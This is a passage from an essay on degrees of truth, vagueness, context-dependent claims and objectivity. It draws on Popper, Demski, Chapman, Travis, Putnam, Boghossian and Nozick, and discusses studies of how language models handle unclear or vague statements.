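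The philosopher Karl Popper tried to define these differences in the 1960s. He proposed that theory *A* is closer to the truth than theory *B* if *A* has all of *B*'s true consequences and no false consequences that *B* lacks, and the two don't have the same consequences. In 1974, Pavel Tichý and David Miller independently proved that no false theory can be closer to the truth than another false theory by this definition. Suppose *A* has a true consequence *t* that *B* lacks. Since *A* is false, it has some false consequence *f*. Then "*f* and *t*" is a false consequence of *A*, and it can't be a consequence of *B*, because *t* isn't. So if *A* has a true consequence that *B* lacks, it also has a false one that *B* lacks. A similar argument shows that if *A* lacks one of *B*'s false consequences, it also lacks one of *B*'s true ones. Popper's definition therefore can't rank Newton above Aristotle,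 and no later definition has won general acceptance.

Machine learning has a practical measure of how far the predictions of a model, such as a language model, are from the data. This measure, called the loss, depends on which data we choose. A model of the Earth as a sphere predicts the distances between airports very well but the slopes of ski runs very badly, so it has no single loss.

Wentworth's point about units applies here too. Newton's theory mispredicts how far Mercury's orbit turns by about 43 arcseconds per century, and that error is an angle. If one model has smaller errors than another for every quantity anyone cares about, we can rank them without deciding how much each quantity matters. If each model is more accurate for some of those quantities, the ranking depends on the purpose, and a number for "how true" would have to include a judgement about purposes.

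Ngo thinks usefulness alone can't replace truth, because we also need to explain why a good theory predicts so many different things. That seems right. A spherical model of the Earth predicts the round shadow on the Moon during an eclipse, the way ships disappear below the horizon, and the differences in local time. It would be a strange coincidence for the model to get all of these right if the Earth weren't close to a sphere. But we can explain its success by saying that the Earth's surface is within 15 km of a sphere, which is simply true.

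The case for degrees of truth is stronger where nobody yet knows what the error is. Physicists have good reasons to say that general relativity is nearly true, but they can't replace that with an exact statement of its error, because they don't have the theory they would need to work it out. "Nearly true" then means that they expect the next theory to keep most of general relativity's predictions. Later research could refute that claim, and we can give it an ordinary credence.

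### A sentence about itself

Abram Demski, who works on mathematical theories of rational agents, gave a separate defence of fuzzy truth that doesn't depend on the vagueness of everyday words. Suppose an agent thinks in a perfectly precise language and can think about whether its own sentences are true. It can then form the liar sentence, "This sentence is false", which is false if it is true and true if it is false. Alfred Tarski proved in the 1930s that a sufficiently rich language with ordinary logic can't define truth for its own sentences.

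If truth comes in degrees, the liar sentence, "this sentence is false", has a consistent value. If that value is *x*, the claim that the sentence is false has the value 1 − *x*. That claim is the liar sentence itself, so *x* = 1 − *x* and *x* = 0.5.

A third truth value alone wouldn't be enough. If the only values are 0 (false), 0.5 (half true) and 1 (true), the sentence "This sentence is either false or half true" has no consistent value. If its value is 0 or 0.5, its claim is right, so its value should be 1. If its value is 1, its claim is wrong, so its value should be 0.

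Demski's solution allows a sentence to have any truth value from 0 to 1, but only if the rules are continuous, meaning that a small change in one sentence's value never causes a jump in another's. Suppose a sentence says something about its own value *x*, and what it says is true to degree *f*(*x*). The value is consistent if *f*(*x*) = *x*. Since *f*(*x*) lies between 0 and 1, the difference *f*(*x*) − *x* can't be negative at *x* = 0 or positive at *x* = 1. If *f* is continuous, the difference must therefore be zero for some *x* from 0 to 1.

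The drawback is that the language can't contain the phrase "not completely true", which would be fully true of every value below 1 and drop suddenly to 0 at 1. If the language included the phrase, "This sentence is not completely true" would have no consistent value. The agent can only use approximations, such as *f*(*x*) = min(1, *k*(1 − *x*)), which drops more steeply as *k* grows. The corresponding sentence then has the value *k*/(*k* + 1), which is 0.9 for *k* = 9 and 0.99 for *k* = 99.

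Demski accepts this limit. Following the philosopher Hartry Field, he treats "true" as a vague word itself, so there should be no way to pick out complete truth exactly. That is consistent, but people explain the theory in a language that can express "exactly 1", and the agent couldn't follow their explanation. Words such as "every" also make it possible to pick out complete truth again. Suppose "very" squares a value, so that 0.9 becomes 0.81. Each extra "very" is continuous, but "true however many times we add 'very'" has the value 1 if the original value was 1 and 0 if it was anything less. Demski notes that Field has a complicated repair for this problem.

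The liar sentence is a reason to allow intermediate truth values in a language that can describe the truth of its own sentences. It is much weaker evidence that "he is tall" has an intermediate value, because that sentence isn't about truth. Demski links the two by saying that fuzzy values put cases in order. Someone who calls Jeff bald must also call Sid bald if Sid has less hair, and each context sets a threshold somewhere along the order. Supervaluationists can accept all of this, because moving a threshold is the same as moving a cut-off.

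### How language models judge unclear cases

Researchers have begun to test whether language models recognise claims that are neither true nor false. *Neither True nor False* (Nakshbandi, An and colleagues, 2026) uses sentences about groups. Suppose that three of five patients improved after taking a drug. Neither "The patients improved" nor "The patients didn't improve" is true, because only some of them improved, and many linguists hold that neither sentence is false. Some explain this with a form of supervaluationism, in which "the patients" can mean "some of the patients" or "all of the patients" and each sentence is true on only one of these readings.

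Nakshbandi and colleagues built 1,000 test items from 100 such situations and had seven open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters label each item "True", "False" or "Neither". The models were almost perfect on sentences with "all" or "not all", and on groups whose members were all alike. But for mixed groups, they answered "Neither" to both sentences in only 5% of situations on average, and the best model did so in 15%. They labelled the negative sentence false 84% of the time. Most often, they seem to have treated "the patients improved" as "all of them did" and "the patients didn't improve" as "none of them did", and so labelled both false.

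Explaining the linguistic rule in the prompt had unpredictable effects. The model Yi-1.5 gave two correct answers in 56% of situations, up from 1%, but Llama-3.1 called both sentences false in 99% of situations, up from 54%.

Each model received a basic prompt to act as a strict logician, which may have encouraged the strict reading. The models were also small and at least two years behind current ones. The test isn't about vagueness itself, because the number of patients who improved is exact and "improved" has no borderline cases in the test. The results still suggest that a summary written by such a model could misreport mixed evidence as showing no effect. If a study reports that three of five patients improved, a model that answers "false" to "the patients improved" may leave a doctor thinking that the drug did nothing.

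*Are LLMs Models of Distributional Semantics?* (2024) tested language models on vague, graded words such as "many" and "few" and on exact expressions such as "more than half". The researchers expected models to do better with the graded words, because people learn those from patterns of use. Instead, models did better with the exact expressions, where they tended to match people's inferences.

*VAQUUM* (2025) pairs images with people's ratings of how well a statement such as "there are many" fits each image. Models that process both images and text followed the human pattern to some extent, but how closely depended on how the researchers asked, so it is hard to say whether such a model has a stable threshold for "many".

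*Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?* (2026) describes how Claude Haiku, a smaller model from Anthropic, turns instructions with vague words such as "slightly" and "somewhat" into numbers. The model kept the broad order from weak words to strong ones but often lost the difference between neighbouring words. When the prompt gave the current setting, that setting affected the number more than the word did. Making the model's output more random spread the numbers out but did not restore the finer distinctions.

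The study covers one model and has no human comparison yet. People may not distinguish "slightly" from "somewhat" very consistently either. Still, a nurse who wants the refrigerator colder would do better to give the agent a temperature.

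## Context-dependent claims and objectivity

A nurse who asks an AI agent for 4°C instead of "slightly colder" has removed the vagueness from her request. But some claims are true in one situation and false in another without being vague. Critics of the reality anchor can also use these claims in their argument, and a few examples have become standard.

### Water in the cells of the eggplant

The computer scientist Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores published one of these examples in their 1986 book *Understanding Computers and Cognition*. One person asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator, and another says yes. The first looks, can't see any, and asks where it is. The second answers that it is in the cells of the eggplant.

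The answer is useless to someone who is thirsty. The writer David Chapman takes up the example in *purpose of meaning*, a page on his website Meaningness, and describes other situations in which "yes" would be a good answer. In a biochemistry laboratory, the questioner may want to store a chemical that traces of water would ruin, and an eggplant gives off water vapour. Two people lost in a desert may find an eggplant bush growing in an abandoned refrigerator and be glad to squeeze the fruit for water.

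The eggplant contains water in all these cases, but the reason for asking differs. Winograd and Flores concluded that an appropriate answer has to be relevant to the questioner's background and purpose.

Chapman uses the example to explain what he calls "nebulosity", or cloud-likeness. *Clouds and eggplants*, also on Meaningness, points out that clouds have no sharp edges and that their colours and shapes can't be described exactly. It may be impossible to count them or to say where one ends and the next begins, and some fall between the recognised types. Chapman thinks that everything outside mathematics and fundamental physics is somewhat indefinite in this way. Even a steel ball has atoms that neither clearly belong to it nor clearly belong to its surroundings. In *Clouds and fields*, another Meaningness page, he says that nebulosity is a feature of reality and not of our knowledge. He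 offers analogies instead of a precise definition, and admits that he finds this unsatisfactory.

In his view, what counts as water depends on what you want it for. He says the eggplant isn't a grey area between water and non-water, and that nobody in the story lacks information. He also doesn't think "water" has two meanings, one for chemists and one for drinkers. A thirsty person might be happy to hear "yes" if there were lemonade in the refrigerator, and no list of meanings would cover every case like that.

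This seems right, but "nebulosity" then refers to two different things. Knowing someone's purpose settles the answer to the refrigerator question, but it may not help us count the clouds in the sky. The eggplant example therefore shows that a question can be incomplete, which is a weaker claim than that the world is indefinite.

### Hexagonal France and painted leaves

In *How To Do Things with Words*, the philosopher J. L. Austin says that "France is hexagonal" may be good enough for a general but not for a geographer, and that it is a rough description rather than a true or false one. Similarly, he considers "Lord Raglan won the battle of Alma" acceptable in a school book but an exaggeration in a work of historical research. Raglan commanded the British army there in 1854, but some of his subordinates never received his orders.

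Both examples show that we hold the same words to different standards of accuracy on different occasions. Austin concludes that we use "true" and "false" to assess, in a general way, whether a statement is the right thing to say given the circumstances, the audience and the speaker's purposes. In his view, this also depends on the facts and on the speaker's knowledge of them, so truth is not just whatever works.

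We could describe France's shape the way Wentworth describes the distance to a shop, by stating the error. We could lay the best-fitting regular hexagon over a map and measure how much of France falls outside it. The general and the geographer could accept that measurement and still disagree about whether to call France hexagonal.

Charles Travis's example, which Hansen quotes in *Just What Is It That Makes Travis’s Examples So Different, So Appealing?*, is harder to treat as an approximation. Pia has a Japanese maple with reddish-brown leaves. She thinks leaves should be green, so she paints them, and then remarks that they are green. According to Travis, she is right, but she is wrong when she later says the same thing to a botanist who phones to ask for green leaves for a study of leaf chemistry.

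The paint is plainly green and the leaf underneath isn't, so describing the shades more precisely would not help. Travis calls this "occasion-sensitivity". He holds that a sentence's meaning only limits what people can say with it, and that a speaker says something true or false only by using the sentence on a particular occasion.

Hansen worried that readers might agree with Travis only because he supplies the verdicts along with the story. He and Emmanuel Chemla had already seen this happen with another of Austin's examples, about a man who drives over a child's go-cart. Austin thought the man drove over it intentionally but not deliberately. When Hansen and Chemla attached the opposite verdict to the story, participants' judgements reversed. When they attached no verdict, participants' judgements didn't match Austin's.

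Hansen and Chemla therefore tested Travis's cases without his verdicts, varied the order, and included both "the leaves are green" and its denial in each setting. Judgements still shifted in the direction Travis described. Ziółkowski and Zyglewicz, in *Truth-conditional variability of color ascriptions*, found the same shift in a larger study of the leaves. Participants' agreement that Pia's claim was true averaged 3.63 on a scale from 1 to 5 when a friend wanted leaves for a stage set, and 2.52 when the friend wanted them for a chemistry study. Among other participants, who read "These are green" instead, the averages were 3.78 and 2.36.

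The effect is real, but both averages are fairly close to the middle of the scale, so many participants must have disagreed with Travis about at least one setting. In an earlier study, Ziółkowski also tested examples with walls, a kettle and apples, and found a clear shift only with the leaves. These results are good evidence that purpose can affect whether people call a sentence true, but weak evidence for Travis's claim that this happens with nearly every sentence.

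### From context to the end of objectivity

These examples suggest an argument against the idea of a shared body of facts.

1. Most claims that matter have no truth value until someone supplies a purpose or a standard.
2. Purposes and standards vary between people.
3. What varies in this way is not objective.
4. So there is no single body of facts for a system to hold.

Chapman would not accept all of the argument that facts are fuzzy. He says that almost any reasonable observer would take "Is there any water in the refrigerator?" to mean water to drink, and that this is as objective as an account of the question's meaning can be. *In the Cells of the Eggplant*, Matuschak's notes on Chapman's book, says that there is often a right answer in a given situation, and that getting it right may be very important.

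Premise 1 has clear exceptions. Hansen cites Zoltán Szabó's observation that nobody can construct a situation in which "The number is even", said of the number four, is false. Outside mathematics, "There is air in the refrigerator" is true on almost any reading. Many important claims are like this. For example, all definitions of death agree on whether nearly any given person is alive or dead, even though doctors and lawyers have argued about whether brain death is death.

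The premise also confuses sentences with what people say with them. Lepore and Cappelen use "radical pragmatics" for the view that the meanings of the words in an English sentence never determine the conditions under which it is true. Even if that view is correct, people rarely encounter a sentence without context. Chapman points out that anything anyone says has countless possible meanings, yet we usually hear only one, and usually the right one. "There is water in the refrigerator" may have no truth value in the abstract, just as "It's raining" has none until we know where, but what a friend says with it to someone who is thirsty is usually true or false.

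Premise 2 is true but misleading, because the right answer depends on the purpose of the person asking rather than on who they are. If the same nurse wants a drink at noon and a dry refrigerator at one o'clock, the right answer to her question changes, while two nurses who both want a drink should get the same answer. People can also share purposes, as the staff of a clinic do when they all want the vaccines to work.

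The argument depends most on premise 3, which is false as it stands. The boiling point of water varies with pressure. Once someone states the pressure, the boiling point doesn't depend on who is asking or what they want it to be. Purposes can work in the same way. A thirsty person's purpose determines which question she is asking about the refrigerator, but whether there is a drink in it doesn't depend on what she wants.

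The philosopher Segal describes a watermelon that is green outside and red inside. A greengrocer tells a customer that it is red, because the customer wants to know about the flesh. An artist who wants it for a still life calls it "not red", because only the skin will show in the painting. If the greengrocer says "red inside" and the artist says "not red outside", each can accept the other's claim.

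Chapman's *sort of truth*, also on Meaningness, presents a mathematical version of the problem. Someone who has looked into the refrigerator and found only an eggplant is almost certain that "there is water in it" is sort of true, and almost certain that it is sort of false. The two probabilities add up to nearly 2, but the probabilities of a claim and its negation must add up to 1. As with the spherical Earth, the problem comes from reading one word in two ways. She is almost certain that the refrigerator contains some H₂O, and almost certain that it contains nothing to drink. Neither claim denies the other, so their probabilities can add up to more than 1.

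A single body of facts can include facts that vary with context. A table of water's boiling points at different pressures is one example, even though water has no single boiling point. A system could hold facts about refrigerators in the same way, as long as it also kept track of which question each one answers. The conclusion that there is no single body of facts would still be true if the phrase meant a list of short sentences, each true for everyone on every occasion, because we have no such list.

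### Can the context always be written out?

This reply assumes that someone can state the missing standard. Abram Demski, who defended fuzzy truth, thinks this is always possible in principle. He thinks that what people say to one another depends heavily on context, but that each person translates it into an internal language whose sentences keep their meaning from one occasion to the next. Otherwise, it would be hard to say what makes a belief accurate. Reasoning also needs words to keep their meanings. If a word changes its meaning between an argument's premises and its conclusion, we blame the choice of word rather than the rules of logic. But it is often efficient to let the listener work out what was left unsaid, so people constantly create new cases that need translating.

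Winograd and Flores say that our implicit beliefs and assumptions "cannot all be made explicit", and Chapman agrees that nobody can specify the full context. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, was more hopeful. In his reply to Winograd and Flores (McCarthy 1986), he admitted that some of their examples were a problem for existing formal methods, and suggested that the refrigerator question might need "formalized contexts". He later developed the notation ist(*c*, *p*), which means that proposition *p* is true in context *c*. This lets a program hold both ist(*kitchen*, *no water*) and ist(*laboratory*, *water*) without contradiction, but someone still has to work out which context applies.

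Both sides can be right, because answering a question doesn't require the full context. A thirsty person's question becomes "Is there at least a glassful of something safe to drink?" Her mood and the history of refrigeration are also part of the context, but they don't affect the answer. A new case may require another clause, for example if the only bottle is frozen solid. Such cases may be endless, so that no wording covers them all, but the question about today's refrigerator can still have a definite answer.

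Chapman's own example of ravens shows why the extra detail is useful. "All ravens are black" may be more or less true because every raven is a very dark grey, in which case any particular raven is more or less black too. Or it may be more or less true because nearly all ravens are black and a few are magenta, in which case the next raven could be magenta and "it is black" would be entirely false. Someone who knows only that the generalisation is "sort of true" can't tell which conclusion to draw. Chapman reasonably replies that making such claims exact often takes a lot of work and is sometimes impossible, but people can usually make them exact enough for the decision they face.

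Richard Ngo gives a harder case, in which a friend predicts that humanity will be "extinct" in a century. He asks her whether she would count people who have uploaded their minds to computers, or a population frozen in the hope of later revival. She may say that she obviously did or didn't mean to include some such cases. For others, she may have no idea, or her answer may depend on how he phrases the question. On some points, she may have no definite meaning that a longer statement could spell out.

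D'Ambrosio, in *Clouds and conceptual analysis*, suggests that the meanings of many expressions are clouds or bundles of closely related intensions. An intension is a rule that determines what an expression applies to in each possible situation. Suppose the friend's "extinct" is such a bundle. It then works like "tall" on the supervaluationist view. Her prediction is true if a virus has killed everyone and false if billions of people much like us are alive, because all the rules agree in those cases. If everybody is an upload, the rules disagree, and her prediction is neither true nor false.

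Ngo is right that some claims have gaps that no further information can fill, but a gap in one part of a claim doesn't create gaps in the rest of it. The friend can also close the gap by deciding what she will mean from now on, which gives her a new prediction rather than revealing what the old one meant. Organizers of forecasting competitions do something similar when they write down in advance exactly what will count as "yes".

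### Three objects or seven

Another argument for relativity concerns counting. Hilary Putnam asked how many objects there are in a world that contains just three individuals, *a*, *b* and *c*. The obvious answer is three. But some logicians hold that any two or more things together make up a further object, as a blade and a handle make up a knife. They would count seven objects, adding *a* + *b*, *a* + *c*, *b* + *c* and *a* + *b* + *c* to the original three.

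Putnam thought that neither answer describes the world as it is in itself, because "object" has more than one possible use and nothing in the world settles which is correct. He called this "conceptual relativity", but he didn't think it made the answers arbitrary. Once we have chosen a way of counting, the number of objects is three or seven, regardless of anyone's culture or opinion.

The usual reply is that we can translate each description into the other. The first logician can translate the second's "There are seven objects" as "There are seven ways to choose one or more of the individuals." The second can translate the first's "There are three objects" as "There are three objects that have no smaller parts." Suppose *a* is red and *b* is black. The second logician says that some object is partly red and partly black, which sounds false to the first, but both accept the translation "There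 is a red individual and a black one."

The philosopher Paul Boghossian compares the two counts to saying that there are eight people at a dinner party and that there are four couples. Similarly, a clinic's two stock programs may report "3" and "30" for the same shelf if one counts boxes and the other counts vials. The numbers contradict each other only if someone reads both as counts of the same kind of thing.

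Putnam could answer that a translation doesn't tell us whether *a* + *b* really exists, and some metaphysicians think this question has a right answer. But two systems don't have to settle it to share facts. They need a translation that keeps true statements true and false ones false. In Putnam's example, anyone can work one out in a few minutes. Finding one may be much harder with an AI like the one guarding the diamond, but that would be so even if there were only one correct way to count.

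### Boghossian's case against relativism

Some people draw a much more general conclusion, that every fact holds only relative to some theory or outlook. Boghossian argued against this in *Fear of Knowledge* (2006). Suppose a relativist denies that it is simply a fact that dinosaurs existed, and says the only fact is that, according to a theory we accept, they existed. Boghossian asks whether it is simply a fact that we accept this theory.

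If it is an absolute fact that we accept a theory according to which there were dinosaurs, then the thesis that all facts are relative is false. It would also be strange if facts about what people accept were absolute but facts about dinosaurs were relative. If it isn't an absolute fact, the relativist has to say that, according to a theory we accept, there is a theory we accept according to which there were dinosaurs. The same question arises about that statement, and about each one that follows. The only facts left would be infinitely long, and nobody could state or understand them.

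Boghossian's argument seems to succeed against relativism about everything, although a relativist might reply that an endless series is often harmless. If it is raining, then it is true that it is raining, and true that this is true, and so on. That series is harmless because "It is raining" is complete without the rest of it. On the relativist's view, however, each statement about dinosaurs is incomplete without the next, which specifies what it is relative to, so there is never a complete statement.

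He accepts that it doesn't refute more limited forms of relativism. A passenger asleep on a train is at rest relative to the train and moving relative to the platform. She isn't simply at rest or simply moving, but it is a fact that she is at rest relative to the train. Similarly, Pia's leaves are green relative to a stage designer's needs, and that fact isn't itself relative to some further outlook.

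### Objectivity as invariance

Premise 3 equated what is objective with what doesn't vary. In *Invariances* (2001), Robert Nozick defended a more careful version of that idea. He argued that an objective fact stays the same under certain transformations, such as a change of observer or of units, and that a fact is more objective if it does so under a wider range of them.

Nozick drew on special relativity, in which observers in relative motion can measure different times and distances between the same two events. One observer might find the events 5 seconds and 3 light-seconds apart, while another, moving at 60% of the speed of light relative to the first, finds them 4 seconds apart and in the same place. Both get the same result if they square the time and subtract the square of the distance, since 5² − 3² = 4² − 0² = 16. Physicists treat this quantity, the interval, as belonging to the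 events themselves and not to anyone's point of view.

Temperature is a more familiar case. The claim "10°C is twice as hot as 5°C" depends on the scale, because the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 50° and 41°. Ratios of temperature differences are the same on both scales. If a refrigerator should be between 2°C and 8°C but is at 12°C, it is too warm by 4 degrees, which is two-thirds of the width of the permitted range. In Fahrenheit, it is too warm by 7.2 degrees and the range is 10.8 degrees wide, so the ratio is still two-thirds.

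It is hard to say which transformations count. The choice matters because nothing would be invariant if we allowed all of them, and everything would be if we allowed none. Nozick thought that we learn which ones matter as science progresses, and revise the list along with our theories. But since we already need some facts to choose the transformations, invariance is more useful as a test of objectivity than as a definition.

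If we vary the questioner's purpose, "There is water in the refrigerator" fails the test, but "It contains an eggplant and nothing to drink" passes. Researchers test language models in a similar way when they reword a question or change the user's supposed qualifications. If the answer changes even though the question's meaning hasn't, something other than the facts is affecting it. A consistent answer is weaker evidence than it may look, because a model can give everyone the same wrong answer.

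### Pluto's mass, Pluto's status and a boiled lobster

The argument from context succeeds to different degrees with different kinds of claim.

Measurements give the critique the least support. Chapman's own example of a claim that merely states a fact is that Pluto has a mass of (1.303 ± 0.003) × 10<sup>22</sup> kilograms. Pluto's thin atmosphere has no sharp upper edge, so Chapman could call Pluto nebulous. But the whole atmosphere weighs only about a millionth of the stated margin of error, so where we draw the edge doesn't affect the figure. The figure is the same for an astronomer and an astrologer, and converting it to pounds changes the number but not the mass. Purposes still determine whether the measurement is worth making and how precise it has to be. A clinic recording a refrigerator's temperature also has to say where it measured, because the top shelf may be warmer than the bottom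 one.

Whether Pluto is a planet depends partly on which definition of "planet" we choose. In 2006, the International Astronomical Union defined a planet in our solar system as a body that orbits the Sun, has enough gravity to be nearly round, and has cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit. Pluto meets the first two conditions but not the third. Some planetary scientists prefer to define a planet as any round body too small to be a star. By that definition, Pluto and the Moon are both planets.

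Once someone states the definition, the answer no longer depends on the speaker. A language model that learned from old textbooks to list nine planets is out of date about a convention, but needn't be wrong about the objects themselves. The critique is right that observing Pluto more closely can't settle which definition to use, but the choice isn't arbitrary. The astronomer Steven Soter calculated that the Earth has about 1.7 million times the mass of everything else in its orbital zone, while Pluto has about 0.07 times. Anyone interested in how planets form has good reason to distinguish such different bodies, whatever they decide to call them.

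The critique is strongest for words such as "cruel". Bernard Williams called these "thick" ethical concepts because they describe and evaluate at once. Someone who calls an act cruel usually implies that it causes suffering and that the suffering counts against it. Austin wanted to undermine what he called the "value/fact fetish". Putnam later argued that a historian who calls an emperor cruel describes and condemns him with the same word.

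Suppose a cook drops a live lobster into boiling water. Whether lobsters can feel pain is a question of fact, and a 2021 review for the British government found substantial evidence that they can. Two diners may accept this and still disagree about whether the cook is cruel, because one thinks cruelty requires wanting to cause pain and the other thinks indifference to easily avoidable pain is enough.

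We can write out both standards, and the cook's act then has a definite status under each. That was enough to end the factual dispute about Pluto, but the diners will probably feel that we have changed the subject. They wanted to know whether the cook deserves to be condemned, not how to use a word. A person who condemns only deliberate torment disagrees with one who also condemns indifference, even after both have defined their terms.

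R. M. Hare thought that we can always separate what a word like "cruel" describes from the attitude it expresses. John McDowell doubted this, arguing that an outsider who didn't share the concern behind the word might be unable to predict which new acts people would apply it to. Language models complicate his argument because they can often predict how people use the word, and it is far from clear that they share that concern. But they learned from an enormous number of examples, so their success doesn't show that anyone could replace "cruel" with a short, neutral definition.

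The argument from context still doesn't show that nothing is objectively cruel. Setting fire to a cat for fun is cruel by any standard that people seriously defend. In the lobster case, moral realists think one diner is right, while those who doubt that ideal reasoners would converge expect the disagreement to last. A perspectivist dataset could record how many people take each side without labeling either side correct. A model can report that division, along with what biologists know about the lobster's nervous system. It can't settle the disagreement by looking up the appropriate standard, as it can with Pluto, because the diners disagree about the standard itself.
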